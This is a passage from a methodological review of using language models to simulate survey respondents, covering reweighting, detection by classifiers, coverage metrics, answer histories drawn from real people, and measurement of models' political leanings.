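FR-LLM needs accurate target shares, but its targets are predictions from the single-question model. To test the effect of this, Huang and colleagues replaced the predictions with shares derived from the real answers they had held back. The divergence fell from 0.024 to 0.002 on single questions, from 0.022 to 0.002 on combinations within a topic, and from 0.060 to 0.020 on combinations across two topics. Inaccurate shares had therefore caused most of the remaining error within topics, while links between topics remained a source of error even with nearly perfect shares. A researcher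 who has published survey results for the target population could use the shares from those results as targets.

Matching the real share of people who give each answer does not correct errors in the correlations between answers. In Wu and Xiao's debt example, the real shares of people with credit-card debt and with car loans are consistent with anywhere from 0% to 40.6% of people having both. The survey figure was 28.0%, while the estimate is 21.2% if the two debts are assumed to be unrelated among people who gave the same answer about investments. Narrowing the range further requires either data from people who answered both questions or a model that has learned how the two answers are related.

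Bang and colleagues show the same limit in practice. On one survey, they adjusted each persona's answer probabilities so that the overall shares matched the human ones. Correlations between opinions on unrelated issues were still 1.54 times the human level for Qwen and 2.43 times for Gemma. Giving each persona its own fixed, randomly drawn departures from the party line worked better. When agreement between repeated answers was 90% of the human level, Qwen's correlation error on that survey was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two samples of real people.

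Reweighting also needs enough different questionnaires. When Huang and colleagues generated only one candidate per respondent, the largest error in any answer share after reweighting was about 20 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 points with 16 candidates. Uneven weights still reduced the pool's effective size to 58% of its actual size.

This requirement is particularly hard to meet with maximum-probability selection, which gives only one questionnaire per starting condition. In the earlier coin-toss example, every chain answered either Yes to both questions or No to both. Any set of weights would give the two questions the same Yes share, so reweighting could not produce the model's own shares of 55% and 35%.

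## Whether the generated respondents resemble real ones

A generated sample can match real people on the share giving each answer and on the correlations between pairs of questions, yet still contain respondents whose full sets of answers resemble no real person's. To compare full sets of answers, some researchers train a classifier to tell generated questionnaires from real ones, and others measure how far each real respondent is from the most similar generated one.

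### Telling generated questionnaires from real ones

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind on their chains of 25 census questions, in which the models sampled every answer. They mixed each model's completed questionnaires (100,000, or 500 for GPT-4) with an equal number from randomly chosen real people, then trained a classifier to distinguish the two.

The classifier was right more than 90% of the time for every model on questionnaires it had not seen in training, whether or not the researchers had shuffled the answer options. Random guessing would be right half the time. When the researchers repeated the test on the open-weight models with questions from the 2016 American National Election Study, the classifier was right at least 99% of the time.

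A classifier's accuracy sets a minimum for the total variation distance (TV) between the real and generated profiles. Let p(x) be the probability of profile x among people and q(x) its probability among generated respondents, with equal numbers of each. The best possible classifier always picks the source that gives the profile the higher probability, so its accuracy is

½ Σ max(p(x), q(x)) = ½ (1 + TV).

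No other classifier can do better, which means that

TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1.

*Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves this bound, and *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) uses an equivalent form to check synthetic data against real data. An accuracy of 90% implies a distance of at least 0.8, and 99% implies at least 0.98. (Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put the distance for the census questions above 0.9, which an accuracy of 90% does not guarantee.)

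The two invented towns show why the bound is only a minimum. Their answer shares are identical, so a classifier given one answer per person is right half the time, and the bound is zero. A classifier given both answers can label a person "first town" whenever the two match. It then correctly labels 80% of the first town and 50% of the second, or 65% overall, and the bound rises to 0.3, which is the true distance.

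A classifier's high accuracy doesn't show what is wrong with a sample. Suppose 50% of real people but 70% of generated respondents answer Yes to a question. The best classifier would correctly tell the two groups apart 60% of the time using that question alone, and about 85% of the time using 25 unrelated questions with the same error. The models in the census experiment had large errors on single questions, so the test could not show whether the answer history helped or hurt.

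Respondents generated by newer models are just as easy to detect. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models released between late 2024 and mid-2026. Each model was given details such as age, education and job for 100 real Lithuanian employees, and answered a 68-item survey about work as each of them. It answered all the items in one reply, with sampling. A simple classifier separated every model's respondents from the real ones, with a median AUC of 0.99. AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random generated respondent as more likely to be generated than a random real one, so 0.5 would be chance. The generated respondents also used less of the answer scale. The standard deviation of one respondent's answers averaged 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for real respondents.

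A summary score can miss such differences. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined answer shares, correlations and several other properties into one number between 0 and 1. The best model scored 0.81, and the real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.89. But in the follow-up study, *Probable but Not Valid*, a second sample of 100 real employees averaged only 0.79 when compared with the first 100, and eight language models scored higher. At this sample size, the score cannot reliably rank models against real people.

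### Distance to the nearest respondent

A classifier gives one result for a whole sample. Kumagae and Kaneko developed a measure of how well generated respondents cover the variety of real ones. They treat each respondent's answers as a point and define the distance between two points as the average difference across the questions both respondents answered. For ordered options, the difference is the gap between the two answers divided by the range of the scale. For unordered options, it is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they don't.

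To calculate the respondent coverage gap (RCG), Kumagae and Kaneko measure the distance from each real person to the nearest generated respondent. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, so that a few very unusual people do not determine the result, and divide it by the 95th percentile of each real person's distance to the nearest other real person. The off-support ratio (OSR) has the same denominator, but its numerator uses the distance from each generated respondent to the nearest real person.

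Suppose five people answer two questions on a scale from 0 to 10. With so few respondents, the example uses the largest distance instead of the 95th percentile, and it measures distances in scale points.

| Sample | Answers to the two questions | RCG | OSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | (1, 1), (3, 3), (5, 5), (7, 7), (9, 9) | | |
| Too typical | (4, 4), (5, 5), (5, 5), (5, 5), (6, 6) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
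| Wrongly combined | (1, 9), (3, 7), (5, 5), (7, 3), (9, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Each real person is 2 points from the nearest other real person. In the "too typical" sample, the people at (1, 1) and (9, 9) are 3 points from the nearest generated respondent, so the RCG is 3/2. Every generated respondent in that sample is within 1 point of a real person, so the OSR is 1/2. The "wrongly combined" sample has exactly the right answer shares on each question, but its respondent at (1, 9) is 4 points from the nearest real person.

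The target for the RCG is 1. A sample that copied the five people exactly would have an RCG of 0, but a new sample of people should be about as close to the first sample as its members are to one another, giving an RCG of about 1. Kumagae and Kaneko confirmed this by replacing the generated respondents with separate groups of 100 real people, whose RCG averaged 1.001 on one survey and 1.000 on the other.

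### Six models and three statistical baselines

Kumagae and Kaneko used 100 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey (WVS) and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES). They sorted the real respondents into groups that shared up to eight attributes, such as women in their thirties, and selected 1,333 groups with at least 100 people each. Each of six models then generated 100 respondents per group, with the group's attributes as the persona, which took 13.3 million calls per model.

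The models were gpt-5.4-nano, gemini-3.1-flash-lite and four open-weight models with 9 to 70 billion parameters. They answered one question at a time, in random order, with up to three of the respondent's earlier answers in the prompt. Llama-3.3-70B sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.6, and the other models used a temperature of 1.

Three statistical baselines generate answers without a language model. Independent draws take each answer separately from the group's real answer shares. A two-class model divides people into two types, gives each type its own answer shares, and draws from those. A Gaussian copula reproduces both the answer shares and the correlations between pairs of questions.

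| Source of respondents | RCG, WVS | OSR, WVS | RCG, ANES | OSR, ANES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.199–1.275 | 0.722–1.013 | 1.277–1.370 | 0.838–1.213 |
| Independent draws | 1.158 | 0.989 | 1.250 | 1.078 |
| Two-class model | 1.105 | 0.959 | 1.143 | 0.950 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 0.946 | 1.091 | 0.976 |
| Other real people | 1.001 | 1.001 | 1.000 | 1.002 |

On both surveys, every language model covered real respondents less well than independent draws did. This is a poor result because independent draws ignore every connection between a person's answers.

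Kumagae and Kaneko fitted the baselines to the same groups they evaluated them on, which gave the baselines an advantage. In the larger groups, they also fitted the baselines to one set of people and evaluated them on another. Every model still did worse than every baseline, except that Llama-3.3-70B matched independent draws on ANES. Blank answers explain only part of the gap. People skipped 6% of the ANES questions and the models skipped hardly any, but when Kumagae and Kaneko blanked out generated answers in a similar pattern, the models' RCGs fell by at most 0.05 and stayed above that of independent draws.

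Earlier measures would not have revealed the problem. Independent draws on the WVS scored 0.994 out of 1 on the correlation measure of Williams and colleagues, which uses only group averages.

### Too typical, or like nobody

The models failed in different ways. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, gemma-4-12B and Llama-3.3-70B had OSRs of 0.72 to 0.84 on the WVS and 0.84 to 0.94 on ANES. Their generated respondents were close to some real people, but other real people had no close match, as in the "too typical" sample. Kumagae and Kaneko call this contraction.

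Gpt-5.4-nano, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b had OSRs of 1.14 to 1.21 on ANES, so some of their respondents were unusually far from any real person. Independent draws combine political answers at random, which also produces such respondents on ANES, but their OSR was lower, at 1.08. On the WVS the three models left people uncovered, but their OSRs were close to 1, so they did not clearly show either pattern.

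Generated respondents can look good if the test concentrates on typical people. When Kumagae and Kaneko replaced the 95th percentile with the median, the three contracting models covered people better than independent draws in five of six comparisons. At the 90th percentile and above, all six models did worse than independent draws on both surveys. A researcher who cares about the middle of the population might therefore accept a sample that would be useless for finding unusual groups.

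*Answering the persona, not the person* found contraction with a different method. It gave two models the attributes of 14,000 people from the European Social Survey and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the people's own. It calculated the effective number of dimensions, which is 15 if all the answers vary independently and 1 if they all rise and fall together. The figure was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. On a common scale, the attributes accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. Most of the disagreement among people with the same attributes was missing from the models' answers.

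### Full and partial histories

Kumagae and Kaneko tested other settings on a smaller set of 78 groups, where the baseline figures differ slightly. Their most relevant change replaced the three earlier answers with the full answer history. The table gives the RCG before and after this change.

| Source of respondents | WVS, up to 3 answers | WVS, full history | ANES, up to 3 answers | ANES, full history |
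|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 1.270 | 1.231 | 1.390 | 1.328 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 1.218 | 1.184 | 1.356 | 1.249 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.268 | 1.258 | 1.354 | 1.276 |
| gemma-4-12B | 1.205 | 1.113 | 1.332 | 1.224 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.268 | 1.193 | 1.338 | 1.276 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.279 | 1.243 | 1.274 | 1.156 |
| Independent draws | 1.161 | | 1.266 | |
| Gaussian copula | 1.040 | | 1.086 | |

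The full history improved coverage in all 12 cases, by about 0.05 on average on the WVS and 0.09 on ANES. The larger gain on ANES is plausible because one political answer is often a strong predictor of the next. But only two of the 12 results, gemma-4-12B on the WVS and Llama-3.3-70B on ANES, were significantly better than independent draws. Five were significantly worse, five did not differ significantly, and none reached the copula's coverage.

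The full history also raised the OSR in 11 of the 12 cases. For Qwen3.5-9B on the WVS, it rose from 0.98 to 1.10, and for gpt-5.4-nano on ANES, from 1.19 to 1.30. A longer history therefore seems to spread the generated respondents out, moving some closer to real people the sample had missed and others to places where there are no real people. One possible reason is that an odd early answer influences every later one, but the experiment did not test this.

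The experiment also doesn't show how much including earlier answers in the prompt helps. The independent draws come from the real answer shares, not from a language model asked each question separately. Measuring the benefit would require a third run with no earlier answers in the prompt.

### Reasoning, stronger models and temperature

Writing out its reasoning before answering helped gpt-5.4-nano. When Kumagae and Kaneko switched reasoning on at a low level, the model's RCG fell from 1.270 to 1.225 on the WVS and from 1.390 to 1.280 on ANES. Higher levels added little. More reasoning made almost no difference for gpt-oss-20b, which already reasoned a little by default. Both models' OSRs fell as reasoning increased, so their respondents became more typical.

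Stronger models had a similar effect. Gpt-5.4 covered people better than gpt-5.4-nano on both surveys, with RCGs of 1.199 on the WVS and 1.262 on ANES. Gemini-3.1-pro-preview improved on gemini-3.1-flash-lite on ANES but was slightly worse on the WVS, at 1.238 compared with 1.218. On ANES, both stronger models matched independent draws or did marginally better. But their OSRs were only 0.69 on the WVS and 0.76 to 0.84 on ANES. A model that better predicts what a typical Republican or retired teacher would say still gives too little weight to those who would answer differently.

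Temperature hardly affected coverage. Between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.5, no model's RCG changed by more than 0.033 on either survey. The OSR changed more in some models. For Qwen3.5-9B on the WVS, it rose from 0.81 to 1.09, so the generated respondents went from too typical to slightly too unusual, but almost as many real people remained uncovered as before. At the highest temperature, about 10% of this model's answers were unreadable.

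### Correcting the answers and adding chains

Correcting the answer shares had one of the largest effects. Kumagae and Kaneko changed generated answers until each group's answer shares matched those of real people on every question. On ordered scales, they moved answers up or down while keeping their order as far as possible. On unordered questions, they changed as few answers as they could. Across all 1,333 groups, the models' RCGs fell to between 1.126 and 1.150 on the WVS and between 1.178 and 1.232 on ANES. On average, this closed about two fifths of the gap between the models and real people.

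After this correction, every model was better than independent draws, by 0.008 to 0.032 on the WVS and 0.018 to 0.072 on ANES. The models' respondents and the independent draws now had the same answer shares, so the difference must come from which answers go together. The models' respondents therefore contain some real information about these combinations, though less than the copula or even the two-class model.

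This correction needs the real answer shares for every group, which a researcher may not have for a new survey. Huang and colleagues reweight whole questionnaires, which should better preserve the links between answers, but nobody seems to have measured their method's coverage gap.

Generating more respondents also improves coverage, because a larger group is more likely to contain someone similar to any given person. Kumagae and Kaneko kept the number of real people in each comparison at 100. These are the RCGs on the WVS for the open-weight models they tested this way.

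| Source of respondents | 100 generated | 1,000 generated | 10,000 generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.271 | 1.193 | 1.130 |
| gemma-4-12B | 1.204 | 1.141 | 1.094 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.267 | 1.189 | 1.124 |
| Independent draws | 1.161 | 1.074 | 1.003 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 0.931 | 0.847 |

With 10,000 respondents per group, the models matched or slightly exceeded what independent draws achieved with 100. If the trend continued, they would need roughly 500,000 to 700,000 respondents per group to reach an RCG of 1, and probably more, since the improvement was already slowing. Even then they would not resemble a real sample, because a group of only 100 real people reaches an RCG of 1. The OSR changed by less than 0.01, so the extra respondents were about as typical as the original ones.

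Repeating the same persona also adds little variety. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, the variation between repeated runs was only 12% of the variation that remained among people after accounting for their attributes.

### What should hold for maximum-probability chains

None of these experiments used maximum-probability selection with a full answer history. The closest test used a temperature of 0.1, which turns a 60% to 40% lead into about 98% to 2%. Only near-ties remain uncertain at this temperature. For example, a 51% to 49% lead becomes about 60% to 40%. Every model in this test still covered people less well than independent draws did, so coverage should also be poor in maximum-probability chains that use similar personas and shuffled questions.

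Contraction should carry over too, and may become more common. At a temperature of 0.1, where a model nearly always chooses the most probable answer, all six models had OSRs below 1 on the WVS. Three of them still had OSRs of 1.11 to 1.16 on ANES, so the low temperature did not prevent strange combinations there.

The benefit of a full history at low temperature is harder to predict, because the low-temperature chains contained at most three earlier answers and the full-history chains used ordinary sampling. If the effects of earlier answers accumulate, combining the two might produce some of the missing respondents, or just more respondents who agree with everything.

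Adding chains helps only if their starting conditions lead to different profiles. In the small example above, five identical respondents at (5, 5) would have an RCG of 2 and an OSR of 0. Correcting the answer shares would not fix such a sample either. If every chain gives the same answers, randomly changing each answer to match the real shares produces exactly the baseline's independent draws, so the language model has no effect on the result.

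The method is harder to apply when the model reasons before it answers. The probability of each option then depends on the reasoning it wrote, so the most probable option after one line of reasoning may differ from the most probable option overall.

Maximum-probability chains should be at least as easy for a classifier to detect when they produce few distinct profiles. Suppose a share h of real people have one of those profiles. A classifier that labels only those profiles as generated correctly labels every generated respondent and mislabels a share h of real people, so the total variation distance is at least 1 − h. In the earlier example of 25 unrelated questions with 80% majorities, one person in 265 gives the majority answer every time. If all the chains returned that profile, the classifier would be 99.8% accurate, even though the model had chosen the most popular answer to every question.

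*Probable but Not Valid* compares selection rules most directly, but without an answer history. It took the probabilities that 14 models gave to every option and turned them into answers in several ways. Sampling brought the answer shares closer to the human ones than always taking the most probable option or the rounded average did. But it also made the pattern of correlations less accurate in every model, and the correlation score fell by more than half in seven of them. The models answered each question almost independently of the others, so correlations could come only from the personas, and random draws weakened those correlations. An answer history should reduce this loss, because later answers can adjust to the sampled ones, but the study did not test this.

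## Histories taken from real respondents

In a chain, the model writes its own answer history. Many researchers instead take the history from a real person's questionnaire and ask the model only for the next answer, which they can compare with the person's actual answer.

### One missing answer

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many*. They reasoned that GPT-3 had learned from an unrepresentative set of internet users, but that researchers could correct for this by prompting it with descriptions of people from a representative survey. This works only if the model assigns an accurate probability to each answer, given the description.

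Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt that listed up to ten facts about a real participant in the American National Election Studies, such as race, age, party and church attendance, and ended with "In 2016, I voted for". They recorded whichever of the two main candidates the model gave the higher probability (maximum-probability selection). The recorded vote matched the participant's own in 85% of cases for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020, an election held after GPT-3's training data ended. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans in all three years, but only 53% to 62% for independents who leaned towards neither party.

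In another study, Argyle and colleagues used something closer to an answer history. They gave GPT-3 an interview script with a real person's answers to eleven questions and had it answer a twelfth, sampling at a temperature of 0.7. They left out each of the twelve questions in turn, which required more than 50,000 prompts. They then measured how closely GPT-3's answers were associated with the person's other answers, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). On average, the associations were only 0.026 weaker than those among people, but some gaps were larger. For example, the association between ideology and church attendance was 0.28 among people, but 0.07 when GPT-3 supplied the answer about church.

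GPT-3 was much worse at matching the share of people who gave each answer. Among voters, it chose "someone else" over Trump and Clinton 52% of the time, compared with 8% of people. It answered "male" for 76% of respondents, although 48% were men.

Argyle and colleagues repeated the study at a temperature of 0.001, which practically means always selecting the most probable answer. GPT-3 then answered "white" for every respondent, and the remaining associations were 0.059 too strong on average. The errors varied about twice as much from one pair of questions to the next.

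In a further check, they calculated the associations from GPT-3's answers alone and found a similar pattern. But GPT-3 had still not generated a whole respondent, because each prompt contained eleven real answers and none of GPT-3's own.

### Why one gap is easier than a whole questionnaire

A history taken from a real respondent is correct and already contains most of what distinguishes that person from others. The model adds only one answer, so a mistake can't affect later ones. When the model generates every answer in a chain, it treats any earlier mistake as evidence about the respondent, which affects the answers that follow. It also has no history to condition the first answer on.

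An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of people say Yes to each of ten questions, and each person repeats their previous answer 90% of the time. Suppose also that a model always gives Yes a probability that is 0.05 too high: 0.55 on the first question, 0.95 after a Yes and 0.15 after a No. The table shows the resulting share of Yes answers.

| Question | People | Real history, sampling | Own history, sampling | Real history, maximum probability | Own history, maximum probability |
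|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 59% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 55% | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 55% | 72% | 50% | 100% |

With real histories, the sampled share is always 5 points too high. With its own history, the share at question t is

sₜ = 0.15 + 0.80 × sₜ₋₁,

which climbs towards 75%. In general, if the model adds an error e to every probability, and a previous Yes raises the probability of another Yes by k, the error in the share grows towards e/(1 − k). With unrelated answers, k is 0 and the error stays at e. The dependence between answers that makes a history useful therefore also makes errors accumulate.

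The contrast is greater when the model always selects the most probable answer. Given real histories, it repeats each person's previous answer from question 2 onwards and is right 90% of the time, which is the best possible result. Given its own earlier answers, the same model answers Yes to all ten questions in every chain, which only about 19% of people would do.

Accuracy on real histories is also weak evidence of how a model behaves after a combination of answers that no real person gave. In Argyle and colleagues' study, "someone else" appeared in over half of GPT-3's voting answers. In a chain, each of those answers would have made the respondent an unusual kind of voter for the rest of the interview. Such problems may help explain why classifiers easily detect questionnaires that a model filled in entirely by itself, but the two kinds of study used different models and questions. A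 direct test would give one model the same questionnaire twice, once with a real respondent's earlier answers and once with its own.

Even when every history is real, predictions for individuals can improve while the predicted answer shares get worse. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* added information about real respondents to the prompt step by step. In 26% of the steps, individual accuracy and the accuracy of the answer shares moved in opposite directions. In one step on a question about the effect of immigration, a Qwen3 model's individual accuracy rose by about 9%, but the total variation distance between its answer shares and the human ones grew by about 11%. The model chose "quite good" 4 percentage points too often before that step and 13 points too often after it.

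### Separating a model's lean from the history's

Real histories can also help measure a model's political bias. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) used the answers that 192 politicians elected to the Swiss parliament in 2023 had given to a voting advice service. Each prompt contained one politician's Yes or No answers to 60 policy questions, written as a conversation in which the model had given those answers. The model then responded to one of seven statements about values, such as that a free market benefits everyone in the long term.

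A history from a left-wing politician should push the model's answer to the left, so one prompt cannot show whether a lean comes from the model or the history. Haller and colleagues therefore repeated each question with every politician's history and calculated

Bias = (1/n) Σ pᵢ − (1/n) Σ Aᵢ,

where pᵢ is the model's probability of Yes after politician i's history, renormalised over Yes and No, and Aᵢ is 1 if that politician agreed with the statement and 0 otherwise. The calculation uses the probabilities directly, without selecting or sampling an answer.

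Suppose 60 of 100 politicians are on the left and 40 on the right, and 20% of the left and 80% of the right agree with a statement. Overall agreement is 44%. If the model gives Yes an average probability of 30% after left-wing histories and 90% after right-wing ones, its overall average is 54% and its bias is +10 points. The mix of histories affects both the model's average and the politicians' average, so subtracting one from the other removes the effect of the mix.

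Errors can still cancel out in the score. A model that gave 10% and 95% would exaggerate the difference between left and right, but its average would be 44% and its bias zero. Haller and colleagues therefore also report how often the more probable answer matched each politician's own, which tests maximum-probability selection.

To test stability, they reworded each statement in 50 ways and calculated the standard deviation of the bias, in percentage points. These are the averages for the instruction-tuned models.

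| Model | No history | Random Yes/No answers | Real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
| OLMo 7B | 37.4 | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |

Adding a history made the scores more stable in every model, but real answers were clearly better than random ones only in the two larger Llama models. In the others, the benefit seems to come from the repeated question-and-answer format. The format also makes it possible to score base models, which rarely gave Yes or No a high enough probability without a history.

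A stable score can still be meaningless. The OLMo base model had the most stable scores because it answered No to almost every question. The content of the history also mattered more than the table suggests. Replacing real answers with random ones sometimes reversed the direction of a model's bias, and the last answer before the target question had an especially strong influence.

Larger models followed the histories better. The instruction-tuned Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters matched 64%, 84% and 89% of the politicians' answers. Always giving the majority answer would have matched 62%. The models' average bias, ignoring its direction, fell from 29 to 9 to 5 points as size increased.

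Instruction tuning sometimes reversed the bias. On whether it is best for a child when one parent stays at home full-time, Llama 3.1 70B had a bias of +21 points in the base version and −26.5 in the tuned one. About 30% of the politicians agreed with the statement, so the average probability of Yes must have fallen from about 51% to about 3%. The base model was close to undecided, and the tuned model's 70% accuracy is the same as if it had answered No for everyone. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the model moved from one political position to another.

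Haller and colleagues found no consistent liberal or conservative lean across the seven statements, except in GPT-3.5, which was mostly liberal. All these scores are relative to Swiss politicians, and a different set of respondents could change them.

### Eight earlier answers

Polling organisations and market-research firms now build simulated versions of real panel members from their demographic records and earlier answers. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) tested what each kind of information contributes. Their sample was 1,000 people from Pew's American Trends Panel, with 63 questions about the economy and inequality, and 1,513 Americans from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), with 27 questions about national identity and politics.

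For each question, the prompt included eight of the person's answers to other questions. A fixed rule picked those eight questions without regard to the answers. For the eleven open-weight models they mainly studied, Wang and colleagues calculated the probability of every option and averaged it across respondents. Because they did not pick a single answer each time, the errors below cannot come from always taking the most probable option or from chance in sampling.

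When the language models were given the eight answers but no demographic record, their answer shares differed from the real ones by 22 to 51 percentage points in total variation distance. A logistic regression given the same eight answers was off by about 2 points. The regression was trained on other people's answers to the target question, which a researcher with a new question would not have. Still, its result shows that the eight answers were enough for a far better estimate once a method was trained to use them. Adding the person's record of 15 demographic facts reduced the median language model's error by less than 1 point.

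Wang and colleagues also checked whether the models reproduced well-established differences between demographic groups, 1,281 in the Pew data and 1,268 in the ISSP data. They ran seven of the models with and without the earlier answers, and the table shows the median share of differences reproduced.

| Information in the prompt | Pew | ISSP |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Eight earlier answers | 16.5% | 15.8% |
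| Demographic record | 40.4% | 33.5% |
| Both | 41.8% | 34.9% |

The earlier answers helped when the model had no other information, but they added only 1.4 points when it already had the demographic record. For predicting individuals, adding the record to the answers reduced the median model's error by only 3% in the Pew data and 1% in the ISSP.

Wang and colleagues kept each person's eight answers but swapped in someone else's demographic record, to see which the models followed when the two disagreed. In reality, people with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account than people with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. After the swap, the median model's predictions for these two income groups differed by 51 points when people were grouped by the income shown in the prompt, but by only 2 points when they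 were grouped by their actual income. In a chain that begins with a persona, the model might likewise follow the persona more closely than its own earlier answers.

The models were worst at reproducing group differences in attitudes. With both kinds of information, the median of the eleven models reproduced 76% of the Pew differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but 22% of those in attitudes. The regression reproduced 92% and 77%, respectively. Larger models did better, but even the best reproduced only about 60% of all the Pew differences, compared with 82% for the regression.

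### 258 earlier answers in Baltimore

A model may do well on an old survey because its training data included the results. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by registering their predictions before the survey took place. Each prompt contained the demographic profile of one of 1,271 Baltimore-area residents and that person's answers to 258 questions from 2025. GPT-4.1, sampled at a temperature of 0.3, then answered the questions planned for 2026, 22 of which formed the main test.

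The 1,161 people who took the 2026 survey were a new sample, so the study could not check predictions for individuals. It instead tested whether the model ranked the questions correctly, for example by average answer. This suits a researcher deciding which draft questions to keep.

| What the questions are ranked by | Rank correlation with the 2026 survey |
|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 |
| Spread of answers | 0.31 |
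| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 |

The results for spread and ideology did not pass the registered tests. The employment result passed only after Bafna and colleagues corrected a coding error that had discarded valid answers. Ideology was a hard test because conservatives and liberals differed so little on these mostly local questions that two random halves of the human sample correlated at only 0.35.

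The average answers were often close too, with a median error of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the distributions differed significantly from the human ones on 20 of the 22 questions, usually because the simulated answers were too uniform. For instance, 85% of simulated respondents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones. The low sampling temperature probably contributed to the uniformity.

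The model copied from the history when it could. Six other questions repeated the 2025 survey word for word, and every simulated respondent with a valid earlier answer gave the same one. Real residents' answers to these questions also barely changed, so copying looked like excellent prediction. Copying failed on the question of whether people had opened their windows in the past 24 hours, where it gave 64% and the 2026 survey found 37.5%.

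Copying does not explain the main result. Predicting each average from the 2025 question with the most similar wording gave a rank correlation of only 0.22. But the registered tests did not include a version without the 258 answers, so they do not show how much the history helped. GPT-4.1 also answered all the new questions in one reply, so its earlier answers could have affected later ones.

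## What the chains show about a model's own opinions

A chain that a model writes by itself doesn't correspond to a real respondent, but it isn't necessarily a record of what the model thinks either. It might support four different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| What the model answers when asked afresh | It answers Yes to Sunday closing in a fresh prompt | Independent questioning, repeated with other wordings and option orders |
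| How its answers hang together | A Yes on religious services makes a Yes on Sunday closing more likely | The probability of the later answer after each possible earlier one, in both question orders |
| What range of respondents it can produce | Some chains favour Sunday closing and others oppose it | The number of different profiles and their distance from real people's |
| What it believes | It holds that shops should close on Sundays | The same position across question formats, in free writing and in other tasks |

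The model gives the first answer in a chain with no earlier answers in the prompt, but every later answer depends on the ones before it. A single maximum-probability chain therefore shows the model's default answer to only the first question, under one wording and one option order, however many questions follow.

### Why different chains are not different convictions

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether shops should close on Sundays and then whether schools should hold a daily prayer. On the first question, the model gives Yes a probability of 0.98. On the second, it gives Yes a probability of 0.90 if the first answer was Yes and 0.20 if it was No. The researcher sets the first answer to Yes in half the chains and No in the other half, then takes the most probable second answer in each. Half the resulting sample supports both proposals and half opposes both.

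The researcher imposed the even split. The model's own probability for (No, No) is 0.02 × 0.80, or 1.6%. Kang also forces both first answers, but weights each branch by the probability the model gave that answer, which would give the unlikely branch little weight.

The (No, No) chains show that the model can continue a questionnaire as someone who opposes both proposals would. But a model trained on the writing of many people should be able to do this whether it leans heavily towards Yes or has no leaning at all, so the chains cannot be used to determine which kind of model produced them.

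As in the earlier two-question example, chains that differ only in question order do not represent different kinds of people, even though the model picks every answer itself. If a model supports Sunday closing when that question comes first and opposes it when it comes fifth, neither answer is as stable as people expect a conviction to be.

Repeated sampling from one model doesn't solve this either because, as Kang points out, it adds random variation around a single set of probabilities. Using several personas or models adds differences between sources, which is closer to how a human population varies.

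### Models as collections of speakers

On one view, a model would continue either side's answers. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) uses the game of 20 questions to explain why. A human player picks an object and answers questions about it, but a chatbot told to think of an object never settles on one. Each of its answers only has to fit the earlier ones, so every object that fits them all remains possible. The paper describes the character the chatbot plays in the same way. A set of characters remains possible, and each answer narrows it. According to the paper, the model need not represent these characters explicitly.

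*Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) also argues against treating a model as an individual with values, because context affects the values it expresses very differently from how it affects people's. The paper proposes measuring how well a given kind of prompt can bring out a chosen perspective. Chains can help with this because it concerns the range of respondents a model can simulate.

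Libovický uses a similar picture to justify counting each conversation as one respondent. If a model is an ensemble of agents, a sampled conversation might correspond to one of them. Libovický also cites a rival metaphor, in which the model is a compressed library and a conversation retrieves one set of knowledge from it. It is much less natural to call that set of knowledge a respondent.

The idea that a model can answer as many different speakers easily explains the effect of planted answers, but it rules out little, because almost any set of answers would fit some speaker. It also doesn't predict which answers will stay the same whatever the prompt, and those answers are the best evidence that the model has stable leanings.

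### Models with stable leanings

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, define a model's ideology as a fairly stable pattern of expressed positions and make no claim about inner beliefs. They asked 43 models, at temperature zero, to answer policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey, as if they were US voters. On the 2022 questions, every model they placed on the ideological scale fell on the Democratic side.

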